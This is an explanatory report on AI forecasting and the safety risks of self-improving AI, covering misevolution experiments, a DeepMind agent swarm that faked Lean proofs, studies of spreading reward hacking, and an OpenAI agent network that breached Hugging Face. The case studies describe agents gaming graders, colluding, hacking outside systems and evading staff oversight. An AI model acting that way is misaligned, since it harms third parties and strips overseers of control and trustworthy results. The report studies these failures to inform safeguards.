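In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did so by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within 6 months usually took between 6 and 18 months.

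Some of the misses were large. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standing in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to such a problem 28 years before that date. In July 2025, Schmidt had been one of the few to predict such fast progress in mathematics.

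Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, but he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated small gains at low scores, and now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

A forecaster who has underestimated progress for 18 months may well still be underestimating it, so this record is a reason to take the early dates seriously. But it covers only one short period, in which progress happened to follow the faster trend, and mistakes on twenty questions about the same trend are not independent. Todd's rule about company leaders also comes from short-range predictions. Extended to Clark's prediction, which was made 31 months ahead, it would give a range from the end of 2028 to early 2034.

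The forecasts most closely related to self-improvement are those about research speed, and these were also too low. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasts were first too fast and then too slow, within about a year and a half.

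*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less favorable count. It comes from AI Forecast Ledger, a small project that tracks the most prominent predictions. By August 2026, five of its twelve predictions had reached their deadlines, and only one had come true. This is partly because the deadlines are strict. The project counts Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025 as a miss, although Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026.

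The forecast that came true was about a test result, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while three of the four that missed were about AI taking over people's work: radiologists becoming obsolete, AI writing nearly all code, and agents joining the workforce in 2025. Todd's examples show a similar split. The forecasts that proved too low were mostly about benchmarks and revenue, while he and most others correctly expected little effect on employment so far. Clark uses benchmark scores as evidence that AI will replace people in one job, AI research. AI companies can reorganise their own research faster than a hospital can reorganise radiology, so the replacement may come sooner there, but no forecast of it has come due yet.

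## Experiments on safety across generations of self-modified agents

If AI takes over AI research, a new version may replace the old one without anyone having checked it. Researchers worry that a fault in one version can pass to the next, that agents may trick or change the evaluator that should catch it, and that people may notice only after later versions have built on the fault, when it is hard to undo. Several experiments have tested parts of this argument, each in a loop controlled by a single team and none on a decentralised network.

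### Who is worried, and why

Developers have reasons to remove human involvement. Yang and colleagues note that expert training data is scarce and expensive, and that human feedback may stop being useful once a model is about as capable as the people giving it.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former staff of frontier companies. Twenty interviewees named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reasons were that it would amplify every other AI risk (18 interviews) and that progress would become too fast for people to understand or control (17). One professor predicted that people would become the bottleneck and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

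Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 accepted, many of whom were found through papers and workshops on self-improvement, so these numbers don't measure opinion across the field. Staff at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Both groups have reasons to lean the way they do. Participants said that people who expect automated research tend to join frontier companies, which have investors to impress, while one student said that academics who raise such scenarios risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

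The participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One objection was that the more precisely somebody defines such a limit, the less it matches the danger it is meant to catch. Almost all participants favoured more transparency. Of the 20 with a clear view on whether companies would keep their best research models to themselves, half expected that they would. Transparency would matter in that case because outsiders can't check a model they don't know about.

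### Clark's compounding errors

Clark's essay forecasting AI research without people gives an example of how faults build up over generations. Suppose a method for keeping models aligned works 99.9% of the time. The chance that it has never failed after *n* generations is 0.999^*n*, which is about 95% after 50 and 61% after 500.

The 99.9% figure is only an example, since nobody has measured the real one. The calculation also assumes that every generation is equally likely to go wrong, that one failure doesn't make the next more likely, and that nobody repairs faults.

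Human checkpoints would change the last assumption. Suppose each generation adds a fault with probability 0.001, and a review then removes an existing fault with probability 0.1. If *p* is the chance that the system is faulty after one review, the chance after the next review is

0.9 × [*p* + 0.001 × (1 − *p*)]

This settles at about 0.0089, or 0.9%. (Just before each review it is 0.99%.) A review that misses nine faults out of ten can therefore still keep the risk low, because an old fault has to get past every later review as well. But the result depends on how good the reviews remain:

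| | Chance of a faulty system after 50 generations | After 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| Each review removes a fault 10% of the time | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Each review removes a fault 1% of the time | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| 10%, but a tenth of new faults are undetectable | 1.3% | 5.6% |
| 10%, but half of new faults are undetectable | 2.9% | 22.5% |

The 1% row shows what might happen if reviewers had too much to read, which Anthropic reports is already the case for code. Faults that reviewers can't detect are worse, because they stay in the system. With such faults, reviews slow the decline in Clark's example but don't stop it, and after enough generations the system is almost certain to be faulty.

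Reviewers could be unable to detect a fault because they no longer understand the model's work, or because the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Clark notes that models can already tell when someone is testing them. The survey *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which hidden behaviours survived safety training, and others in which one model passed a trait to another through training data that showed no obvious sign of it.

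Reviews this weak also do little to prevent a brief lapse. Over 500 generations, there is a 36% chance that at least one new fault gets past its first review, compared with 39% if there are no reviews. If one faulty version could do irreversible damage, each review would have to catch most faults the first time. Catching 90% of them would reduce the chance from 36% to about 5%.

### Agents that got better at their tasks and less safe

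In some experiments, safety declined much faster than in Clark's example. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. It studies changes to an agent's memory, workflow, weights and tools.

In the memory test, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies for later use. The weights of its underlying model, the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, did not change. With the new strategies in memory, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. If each round preserved the same share of refusals, that share was about 82% (0.82³ ≈ 0.55), far below the 99.9% in Clark's example.

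For the workflow test, an automatic search ran for 20 iterations to improve an agent's workflow for solving programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers and selected the best. But when the request was for malicious code, the most complete answer could also be the most harmful. In one case, the workflow selected a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message about doing so.

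Shao and colleagues then tried simple fixes. They told the first agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules, and told the second workflow to consider safety when choosing an answer. Both agents recovered only part of what they had lost:

| | Before | After self-improvement | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
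| Workflow: refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Safety can also fall suddenly. A simulated customer service agent was stable for 50 rounds, then approved an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. By round 60 it had learned to offer refunds too readily. Shao and colleagues used only ten test questions at each stage, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a sudden drop doesn't fit the constant rate in Clark's calculation.

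In a larger test, the researchers gave seven models written histories in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback. One medical agent, whose history showed that patients liked reassurance, told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. The researchers wrote the histories to make the shortcut tempting, so this rate shows how easily agents can pick up a bad habit, but not how often they would in practice.

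Retraining the weights had a similar effect. Models trained with Absolute Zero, the method in which a model invents its own problems, became less safe even though the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before Absolute Zero training. Self-improvement itself may not be the cause, because earlier research found that ordinary retraining can also weaken a model's safety. In either case, a loop that retrains its model would have to measure safety in every round.

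The tool tests measured carelessness more than decline over generations. Agents built a tool for one task and could reuse it for a second, where it might be dangerous. Across eight models, 65.5% of these runs were unsafe. Agents also had to decide whether to adopt public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. Even the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time. An instruction to check for safety raised that model's refusal rate to 69.0%, so it could often spot the danger but didn't look for it unless told to.

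The loops in these experiments selected only for success at the task. Gong and colleagues point out that an evaluator that doesn't measure safety will keep choosing unsafe changes if they help with the task, and that security checks in the selection step can keep those changes out.

### Faults that survive after a test finds them

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built loops that did test for safety. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, language models repeatedly edited small programs that control what an agent is allowed to do, such as open a file or publish a document. The aim was to make the programs more efficient without breaking any rules. Every loop started from a program that the researchers knew to be correct.

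One of these programs checked permission before every action. An edited version saved the result and checked again only when the user's access token changed. It made fewer checks and passed every test. The researchers then added a rule that a user's permission could depend on another person's grant. If that grant ended, the user's token stayed the same, so the edited program continued without permission, while the original program still worked correctly.

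In 72 runs, the team introduced rule changes like this after four generations, together with new tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had edited the programs in 24 of the runs, and 22 of those programs were now unsafe. The programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse actions that were allowed, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The programs had passed every earlier test, but those tests only covered safety under the old rules.

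Whether an unsafe program stayed in use depended on how the loop chose which program to run. Loops that retested the current program soon replaced it with a correct one. Loops that relied on old scores were still running all 22 unsafe programs six generations later. The loop had to retest the program it was about to run, and retesting only the program that the model would edit next didn't help.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw the same failure when they used the archive and selection code of the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 runs, the loop kept an unsafe program through iteration 100 although its archive contained a correct one. Updating the old scores fixed all 22, but tests with new combinations of events still found 3 unsafe programs among the 48. The Red Queen system guards against outdated scores by deleting them whenever its evaluator changes.

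A loop can also keep a faulty program even when its scores are up to date. If the current program and all the proposed replacements fail the test, a rule that keeps the current program until something better passes leaves the faulty one running. This happened in 14 of 84 trials. Going back to the original program fixed all 14, which was guaranteed because the researchers knew the original was correct.

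Going back to the original code also gave the editing model a better starting point. Of the same 42 faulty programs, 14 were unsafe after six generations of editing the faulty code, compared with one when the model edited the original. The difference was largest for the model Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either starting point.

The programs still improved with the safeguards in place. Loops that ran every test on each generation, or returned to an older program that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals. That figure excludes the cost of testing, which might exceed the savings for a program that runs only briefly.

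No person approved the individual edits, so automatic checks can replace much of human review when the rules are clear. But people had written the rules, supplied a correct original and updated the tests when the rules changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on correct tests. Nobody has a complete test for whether a frontier model is honest, and an older version that passed every known test might have the same fault as the newer one.

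Restoring the old version may not undo the damage either. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a coding agent bypasses a permission check and saves the method as a skill. A model that later trains on the agent's work may learn the same method. Deleting the skill would then have no effect on that model, and people would have to trace which other systems had learned from it.

### Evaluators that the loop can influence

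The experiments on old scores assumed that the current tests were right. In a self-improvement loop, agents may partly control the tests. For example, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that its checker relied on.

Gong and colleagues also describe a slower failure. If each new evaluator learns from work that the last one approved, it may inherit that evaluator's blind spots and reinforce them. A fixed evaluator avoids this drift but can still reward the wrong thing in every generation. Chen and colleagues report that when models reward their own outputs, they learn to exploit their own judgements.

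In October 2026, Anthropic reported that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

The tests in use also have weaknesses. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, lists several that speakers described at the July meeting. Models can learn to evade the probes that researchers use to look inside them, some evaluations use far less compute than real deployment, and models have overtaken the experts who grade some benchmarks. If reviewers fall behind in this way, they will detect a smaller share of faults as models improve, and the reassuring 0.9% will no longer apply.

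### Conitzer's case for waiting

The experiments so far involve faults that people know how to test for. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that nobody knows what to test for if self-improvement accelerates rapidly. In October 2026, he joined a working group at a FAR.AI event that tried to list the conditions for starting such a process. The suggestions included fixing security holes, understanding how to align advanced AI with the good of humanity, and making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

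Conitzer thinks the list was so varied because the members were imagining different outcomes. The process might simply fizzle out. If it didn't, he sees three possibilities:

- The AI is a much stronger version of today's, and acts mainly through computers.
- The AI also acts directly in the physical world, for example by running factories and robots, but people can still follow its reasoning.
- The AI thinks in concepts that people can't grasp, so they couldn't give it useful feedback even if it asked for their opinion.

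Better computer security would help in the first case but might not matter in the last. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone could argue convincingly for one of these outcomes over the others, and he wants more clarity before anyone goes ahead. He argues that nobody can call the process safe without understanding its risks, but he gives no probability of disaster.

He also doubts that a human checkpoint would remain meaningful. If judges already tend to defer to simple risk scores in bail decisions, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues that its successor is safe. The approval step would still exist, but the chance of removing a fault, as used in the earlier calculation, would be almost zero.

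Companies might start the process anyway because they fear that a competitor will. People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Conitzer tests this with a simple model of two parties. Each gains 1 by starting its own process, and each process does expected damage *r* to both of them. If the damage adds up, two processes cost each party 2*r*. If one disaster would ruin everything, a second process adds no further damage:

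| Risk | Damage adds up | A second process adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| *r* below 0.5 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| *r* between 0.5 and 1 | Both start and both lose | Both start and both gain |
| *r* above 1 | Neither starts | Stable if both start, or if neither does |

Only the middle row of the first column is a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer thinks the bottom right case is closer to an argument people sometimes give for going ahead, which is that the other side will do it anyway. In that case, neither party wants to start if it trusts the other to wait, so an agreement that both can verify might be enough. This fits Anthropic's stated condition for slowing down. The model assumes that both parties know *r* and agree on it, but AI companies do not.

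### The hope that models will improve alignment

Some researchers hope that each aligned model will help to align its successor, which would then be even better at aligning the next one. Suppose the chance of a new fault in Clark's example starts at 0.001 and falls by 1% with each generation. The total chance of a fault then stays below about 10%, however many generations follow. But if each model is harder to align than the last and the chance rises by 1% each time, the total reaches about 47% after 200 generations, compared with 18% at a constant rate. The hope therefore depends on models getting better at alignment faster than alignment gets harder.

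Claude agents outscored Anthropic's researchers on one alignment problem, which is some evidence that models can help with such problems. However, people had to police the scoring, and the one method tried on a production model produced no clear improvement.

Today's models may be a reasonable starting point. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most current models seemed "pretty well aligned", but that he was still very worried about future ones.

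Conitzer calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms, because the people who build the AI that will do all later alignment research are doing the last piece of that research themselves. That AI is either aligned or not, and they have no say after that. He thinks an automated process would be better than nothing if someone starts the loop anyway, but considers it a "Hail Mary". The objection is weaker if AI does only part of the work, because people could still correct a poor start if they could see what was wrong.

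### Why METR thinks the current risk is low

For now, the main protection may be that models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the catastrophic harm that other misalignment could cause. It rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is.

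Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

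The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

A self-improvement loop would weaken this protection, because it is meant to make models more capable. Safety would then depend more on safeguards and alignment training, and METR did not find good evidence that they could provide it. The change might also come with little warning. Anthropic acknowledges, as limitations of its own assessment, that dangerous abilities could appear suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

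## Agent networks where cheating spread before people could review it

Most of the experiments on safety drift followed one agent, or one line of agents, at a time, but groups add further risks. Once agents can see each other's work, they can all use a trick that one of them finds, and agents that cooperate may manage things that none could do alone. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that individually safe agents often don't form a safe group, and that many copies of a model may misbehave in the same way at once.

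In a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment, a way to cheat spread through a group of agents in under half an hour. In an OpenAI evaluation the same year, hundreds of agents joined an attack on another company.

### A simulated mathematics conference

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro act as mathematicians at a simulated conference. Each agent had its own persona and workspace. The agents had to prove 71 statements, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers set out to study how agents collaborate, not whether they cheat.

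The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library. Whenever the grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library for the others to study. Only the first accepted proof of a statement earned credit, and it closed the problem for everyone else. The instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and earn nothing, but only the grader enforced the ban.

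The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had legitimately solved 37 problems. Then an agent called prover-theta found that it could change what the symbols in a problem meant, so that the statement became trivially true. The wording stayed the same, and the grader accepted the proof. Other agents found such proofs in the library and worked out the trick. By 12:43 the group had used it to pass the remaining 34 problems.

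Even a formal proof checker, the most trustworthy kind of evaluator, did not prevent the cheating. Lean checked the proofs correctly, but they proved the wrong statements. The program around Lean was supposed to block changes to the statements and failed to do so.

Nine agents used the trick without hesitation, and five used it after first refusing. Another 24 objected, and the remaining 62 hadn't noticed the trick by the time the problems ran out. Only 14% of all the agents cheated, but that was 37% of the 38 that knew about the trick.

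The reward gave honest agents a reason to start cheating. An honest agent could spend a long time on a proof and earn nothing because a cheating agent had already closed the problem. One of the five agents that switched to cheating saw false proofs pass without consequences and concluded that the threat in its instructions was a bluff.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes several agents that objected to the cheating. Prover-beta warned other agents privately, filed bug reports and stopped working in protest. Prover-rho posted "This conference is a sham!" on the public board. Prover-phi guessed that the whole conference was a test of alignment, and asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems.

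None of the objectors could remove a false proof from the library or reopen a problem. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run. The Next Web reports that the same behaviour appeared in other runs.

Paglieri and colleagues argue that repairing the grader wouldn't be enough, because agents can find new flaws faster than people can fix them. They want groups of agents to have penalties that increase with repeated offences and ways to settle disputes. They also note that the shared channels helped both sides, since the objectors found the false proofs in the same library that had spread them.

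### How much agents copy each other

The conference alone can't show how much of the cheating came from copying, since some agents might have found the trick without help. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking its instructions.

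Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated.

Catching a cheat didn't reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected entries still showed them code that passed the faulty test. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. A cheat is therefore harder for a reviewer to stop once the system has accepted it.

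Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

A simple calculation shows why it matters how many agents can see each result. If *m* agents see a cheat and a share *q* of them copy it, each cheat leads to *mq* new ones, and cheating grows at first if

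*q* > 1/*m*

If each agent has six neighbours, about 17% of the agents that see a cheat have to copy it for it to keep spreading. If the cheat is in a library that 99 other agents read, just over 1% is enough. The spread slows once most agents have seen the cheat or when the problems run out, as happened at the conference.

Cheating doesn't always spread, however. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

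### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, during ExploitGym, an internal test of hacking skills. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research over six days at OpenAI's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and had the right to redact non-public information.

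OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, and many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

Late on 8 July, one of the stuck agents left a request for help where others could read it. This became an unsanctioned message board, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

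The agents probably attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They hoped Hugging Face held information about the scorer that would help them fool it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and this seemed to be the main reason about 60 of them joined. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the answer, so the attack could not have improved their results.

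The agents divided up the work, and one coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find something out for the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even over a very long run. This complicates any claim that a model is safe because its abilities are limited, since a test of one agent may understate what a thousand can do together. Limited ability was the main reason METR gave for rating the risk from Anthropic's models as low.

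Some agents resisted, but this rarely made a difference. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to join. One vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked machine, and the agent that had suggested it complied. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack joined in. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but dropped them when another agent posted "GO". The investigators found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person or reporting the hacking elsewhere, and none that had done so.

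These counts are uncertain because the transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. The model made mistakes, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them about an attack in which copies of it had taken part.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed its frontier training runs, and Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the days it would usually have taken, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

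### Two groups, two speeds

| | DeepMind's conference | OpenAI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What agents shared | Accepted proofs and messages, through channels the researchers provided | Messages, files and tools, on a board the agents made themselves |
| Resistance | 24 of 100 agents objected, many of them openly | A few refused, and none alerted a person |
| Speed | About 27 minutes from the discovery of the trick to the last problem | Just over two days from the first message to the break-in |
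| When a person could have stepped in | During those 27 minutes, by reading the complaints | From late May, when staff first saw warning signs |

The difference in resistance may be partly due to the reporting channels available. DeepMind's agents had a feedback tool and believed it reached the organisers, while some of OpenAI's agents reasoned they had no way to report what they saw. But the two groups also ran on different models, and in Vaid's experiments the choice of model made a large difference.

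### What an hourly reviewer would have caught

Suppose someone had checked DeepMind's conference once an hour and would have recognised the trick and stopped the run immediately. The chance of a check falling within the 27 minutes is 27/60, or 45%. If false proofs arrived at a steady rate, half of them would on average already be in by then. The reviewer would therefore have prevented

0.45 × 0.5 × 34 ≈ 8

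of the 34 false proofs. Preventing 90% of them would have taken a check about every five minutes.

Even a well-timed check might have missed the cheating. A reviewer checking hourly from the start would have looked at 12:18, three minutes after the discovery. The library would have held about forty proofs, around four of them false, and the grader had approved them all. The next check, at 13:18, would have come 35 minutes after the last problem closed.

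OpenAI has since introduced a rule for its most severe alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Even if an alert had gone off at the moment of discovery, a 30-minute wait would have been too long for the conference. To save most of the problems, someone would have had to pause the run before investigating.

Hourly checks would have been frequent enough to catch the attack on Hugging Face. A reviewer who knew about the board could have checked it 53 times between the first message, at about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, and the first successful break-in, at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July. One person could not have read everything, because the board received about 580 messages and files an hour on average, and reading them at ten seconds each would have taken more than an hour and a half. But the reviewer would only have needed to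 notice that agents meant to work alone were talking to each other.

Staff at OpenAI noticed this but did not understand how serious it was. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, along with agents that had gone online without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using the board to move through the network, and the on-call team decided that the evaluation could continue. In early July, agents caused an outage. The people leading the response did not know what the board meant. Staff rebuilt the affected system, which erased the board as a side effect, and testing resumed.

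OpenAI also had automatic monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on this evaluation. The company says the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an attack by unknown AI agents. Events at the conference moved too fast for hourly review, whereas people at OpenAI had weeks to respond, but the warnings did not lead anyone to stop the agents.

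### What would change on a decentralised network

Neither group was retraining its own model. The mathematicians' trick could survive in the library and in their saved notes, but it didn't change Gemini's weights, and the July evaluation didn't change the weights of OpenAI's agents either. During the research model's earlier training, however, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and OpenAI found that they had sometimes been rewarded for it. The company thinks this may have made the model more likely to behave the same way in July.

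A closed loop that trained each new model on whatever its evaluator accepted could strengthen such habits with every generation. Decentralisation alone wouldn't create that loop. On Hyperspace, for example, a false result could spread the way honest errors can, but this wouldn't change the model the agents run on. Teutonic comes closer to such a loop because its contributors build on each winning model.

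A decentralised network would have no owner who could stop everything. By contrast, DeepMind could have ended the conference at any time. In a separate incident in June, OpenAI agents used a German wiki to swap answers. Clark reports that their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company had intervened. The attack on Hugging Face lost most of its force when a large share of the agents stopped at once, early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. One process could have done that because the agents ran on one company's infrastructure.

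If the agents had many owners, each owner could switch off only their own agents, and would first need a reason to. At the conference, 62 of the 100 agents never noticed the cheating, so an owner who relied on one of them would not have heard about it. A company could still cut off agents that used its model over the internet, but not agents running on weights their owners had downloaded.

Cheating would also be harder to investigate on a decentralised network, where records of the agents' work would be scattered among their owners. Wijk and colleagues could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them because OpenAI held about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and reasoned. If the shared results were public, other agents or people could still check them, as prover-beta did, but every owner would then have to delete a false result from their own copy. Marking it as rejected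 might not be enough, since rejected cheats still spread in Vaid's experiments.

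## Proposals to keep human approval in the loop

Staff at OpenAI had weeks to stop the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but they had to judge the warning signs as they appeared. Several proposals would set in advance when an AI has to stop improving AI. They differ in what triggers a stop, who must approve the next step, what has to stop until then, and who checks that it has.

### The Beijing red line

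On 10 and 11 March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of things that AI should never do. The signatories included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* rules out any AI that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies as well as new systems of similar or greater ability.

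The signatories had in mind the Cold War, when scientists and governments worked together to avert nuclear war. On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by FAR.AI.

Read literally, the red line covers what a system is *able* to do, so a model that could train its own successor would cross it even if nobody asked it to. It also requires human assistance, so approval alone would not be enough. But the wording doesn't settle what counts as approval. People approved the A-Evolve-Training run before it started but didn't approve any of the changes made during it. If one approval can cover several weeks of changes, the red line permits a system to improve itself during that time without human intervention.

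### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have written their own rules for the point at which AI speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, set the threshold at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean either twice the progress or twice the output per researcher, and clarified the definition in version 3.1. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold as the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability gains.

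The two readings differ greatly. Anthropic's researchers estimated in March 2026 that AI had already quadrupled their output, but Cotra's calculation suggests that doubling the pace of progress takes about ten times the labour.

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build, though METR thought Anthropic might have met it by mid-July. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that meeting the threshold commits the company to pursuing the relevant goals on a public list called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. It also promises a risk report every three to six months. It does not have to stop its research or get approval from anyone outside the company.

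Anthropic can also rewrite the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists new versions that took effect on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels for self-improvement. A model reached "High" if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research. One sign of that would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

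The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels. One was for AI that had substantially sped up AI progress, and the other was for AI that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. For both levels, the company planned to review the safety case before large internal deployments as well as public releases.

In these versions, Anthropic's threshold was easier to reach than OpenAI's highest one but required much less once reached. A company whose models improve twice as fast as before would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up at which OpenAI would stop.

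### Telling routine development from self-improvement

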